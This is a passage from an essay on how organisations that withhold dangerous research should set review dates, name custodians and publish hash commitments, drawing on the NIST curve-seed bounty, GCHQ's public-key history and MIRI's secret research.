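Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported in October that the company's AI model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator, which the NSA had started from the computer's clock, and not to a sentence. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes reproducing the result with his own program. The seed for P-256, the most popular curve, came from a clock reading of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

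This nearly rules out a deliberate choice of weak curves. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described an attack in which the NSA could have exploited a free choice among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Valsorda calculated that even if the NSA had been free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998, it would have had only about 2³⁰ options, a trillion times fewer. The program also produces about as many valid seeds that the NSA never published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped them.

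The lost explanation did some harm, but not much. Valsorda wrote that practitioners had no serious concerns about the curves, but that speculation had damaged confidence in sound systems, particularly among non-specialists. In *A Good Day for Cryptography*, Robinson (2026) also wrote that such doubt erodes trust. Robinson works for the Internet Security Research Group, the charity that received the bounty.

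People who suspected a backdoor also focused on only one possible danger. In October Valsorda recommended the NIST curves over their best-known rival, but the weakness he inferred from the NSA's warning in December was unrelated to who chose the seeds.

A short note from 1997 could have prevented the controversy if it had included the program and the clock readings. Critics wouldn't have taken the NSA's word, but they could have run the program themselves. A charity should keep the same kind of record for a withheld result. A note saying "We decided this was too dangerous" will mean little to someone who opens the file in 20 years, and a retired researcher's honest recollection may be wrong.

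### MIRI's unpublished results

Larks, the charity reviewer who stopped donating to MIRI over its secrecy, wrote in 2018 that MIRI had decided in 2010 not to publish a result, for reasons similar to those behind its later policy. As far as Larks knew, MIRI had never released it and had perhaps forgotten it. Outsiders can't tell whether MIRI reviewed the result privately and chose to keep it secret, or never reconsidered it.

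The secret programme that MIRI began in 2017 involved much more work. When MIRI announced in December 2020 that the programme had largely failed, it listed papers from its other projects but promised no write-up of this one and set no date for reconsidering the secrecy. MIRI thought it might reuse some of the ideas, so it had reason to wait to publish. But it needed the departing researchers to write a full internal account before they left, even if no outsider would ever read it.

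Failed research can be worth keeping. Ellis got his idea from a 1944 Bell Telephone report on hiding speech on a telephone line by having the recipient add noise and then subtract it. The system was too impractical to use, but a quarter of a century later Ellis realised from it that two people could communicate securely without sharing a secret first. He could do so only because somebody had written the idea down and kept the report.

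### Setting a review date

The people who decide to withhold a result should set the first review date at the same meeting. In a fast-moving field, a year is probably the longest sensible interval between reviews. If someone else rediscovers the result at a random time and nobody notices until the next review, the result stays secret for an average of six months too long with yearly reviews, and two and a half years too long with reviews every five years.

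At the review, the assessors should reread both the result and the old decision. They can release all or part of the result, or renew the secrecy until a new date. They should renew it only if they can describe a harm that publication would cause now. This test is fairer than the one Ellis described because it doesn't ask anyone to prove that secrecy has no possible benefit. After two renewals, someone who took no part in the earlier decisions should examine the case.

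If the date passes without a review, the outside reviewer should tell the board. Publishing the research automatically would be dangerous, since staff might have missed the date because of illness or an office move.

Some events should start a review immediately:

| Trigger | What counts | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | Another group publishes the result, or the charity learns that someone else has it | Compare the two versions |
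| Leak | A file goes missing, or outsiders learn roughly what the result is about | Warn the people who can defend themselves |
| A fix in place | An agreed share of the people at risk have installed it | Publish, unless the method also works on other targets |
| Loss of expertise | One of the last two people who understand the result plans to leave | Complete the written explanation before they go |

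Outside researchers may rediscover only part of a secret result. Diffie and Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography in June 1976, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies published a method like Cocks's until the following April. During those ten months, GCHQ could have released Ellis's proof and still protected Cocks's work. A charity should name someone to search for rediscoveries every few months, or it may hear about them only by chance.

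Knowing only the subject of a secret can help outsiders discover the rest. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, reports that minutes after he publicly posted a proposed fix for a flaw in a web software library, his server received probes that matched the flaw. He also found that AI agents could work out how to exploit it when he told them only roughly what it concerned. This is one programmer's experience with one fairly simple flaw, and a new theory would be harder to reconstruct. But it suggests that a charity should start a review when the subject of its secret gets out, even if the details don't.

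A fix may also take so long that the trigger never arrives. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws its models have found, with the status of each. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, reports that by early September 2026 Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings but listed only 2,736 on the ledger, and software maintainers had fixed 202. Anthropic had also gone more than three months without updating the ledger. A charity that waits for a fix therefore still needs a review date.

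Anthropic and OpenAI, which confirmed the encryption weaknesses in December, are aiming to move their own systems to safer cryptography in mid-2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. That would be an obvious time to review the secrecy, when the companies could check how many other organisations have also moved and decide whether the methods still need protection.

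### Choosing a custodian

A charity can close before any of its secrets are safe to release. It should therefore arrange in advance for a custodian, such as a university archive or another charity, to take over the files, the decision log and the duty to hold reviews. The agreement should include money for storage and for experts to read the work. The custodian shouldn't be able to publish alone, because one more party could then underestimate the risk and release the work too soon. Publication could require the approval of two outside experts whom the charity names before it closes.

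For very dangerous material, the charity can encrypt the files and divide the key among five custodians so that any three can recover it. If each custodian has an independent 10% chance of losing its share and a 1% chance of misusing it, the chance of losing the key is just under 1%, and the chance that three custodians misuse their shares is about one in 100,000. If a single custodian held the whole key, those chances would be 10% and 1%. The real risks won't be fully independent, so the charity should choose custodians in different countries that don't share staff or computer systems.

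### Proving later what the charity knew

When GCHQ finally released its papers, readers had to trust the dates on them. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* called the parallels with academic research astonishing, but added the condition "if authentic and complete". Schneier reported that experts believed GCHQ. But he also noted that the NSA had sometimes claimed to have invented public-key cryptography before hearing about it from the British, and nobody outside the agency could tell whether this was true.

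A charity can avoid this problem with a cryptographic hash, as the Partnership on AI suggests for withheld papers. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different code. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has shown how to work out an unknown long file from its code, or how to find two files with the same code.

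The charity can use it as follows:

1. Staff write up the result and save a final version of the file, including the date and the names of the people who did the work.
2. They generate a random string of 64 characters and add it to the top of the file.
3. They calculate the file's hash.
4. They publish the hash somewhere that they can't alter later, such as a newspaper or an independent service that signs and dates it.
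5. They store exact copies of the file, including the random string, with the custodian.
6. When the secrecy ends, they release the file. Anyone can calculate its hash and check that it matches the one the charity published.

A properly random string in the file prevents outsiders from confirming even an exact guess at the rest of its contents. Without the string, an outsider who suspected that the file contained one of a thousand short sentences could hash all thousand and look for a match. People who pursued Valsorda's bounty hoped to do roughly this with Solinas's joke. They failed because the seeds had never come from a joke, not because hashing protects short sentences.

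A matching hash proves only that the file existed by the date the hash was published. It doesn't show who wrote the file, whether the result is correct or whether it was ever dangerous. A dishonest group could publish hashes of two files, one predicting that a theory would work and the other that it would fail, and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. To prevent this, the charity should number its hashes and eventually account for all of them.

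Publishing a hash also reveals that the charity is withholding something. The charity should publish the hash without the title of the research, which could help someone rediscover the result. If even the timing would be revealing, the charity can publish one hash on the first of every month, hashing a file of random characters when it has nothing new.

The ordinary method, publishing one hash of the whole file, requires the charity to reveal the whole file to prove any part of it. A charity that expects to release a result in stages can instead hash each section with its own random string, then publish a single hash of the list of section hashes. It can later reveal one section, that section's random string and the list, and readers can check the section without seeing the others.

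Finally, the proof is fragile. The hash becomes useless if staff lose the random string or change even one character of the file, for example by converting it to a new format. The hash function may also weaken. The NIST curves relied on SHA-1, an older function for which researchers have since produced two different files with the same hash. A charity that expects to keep a secret for decades should publish hashes from two unrelated functions, and publish new ones from a stronger function before either fails.
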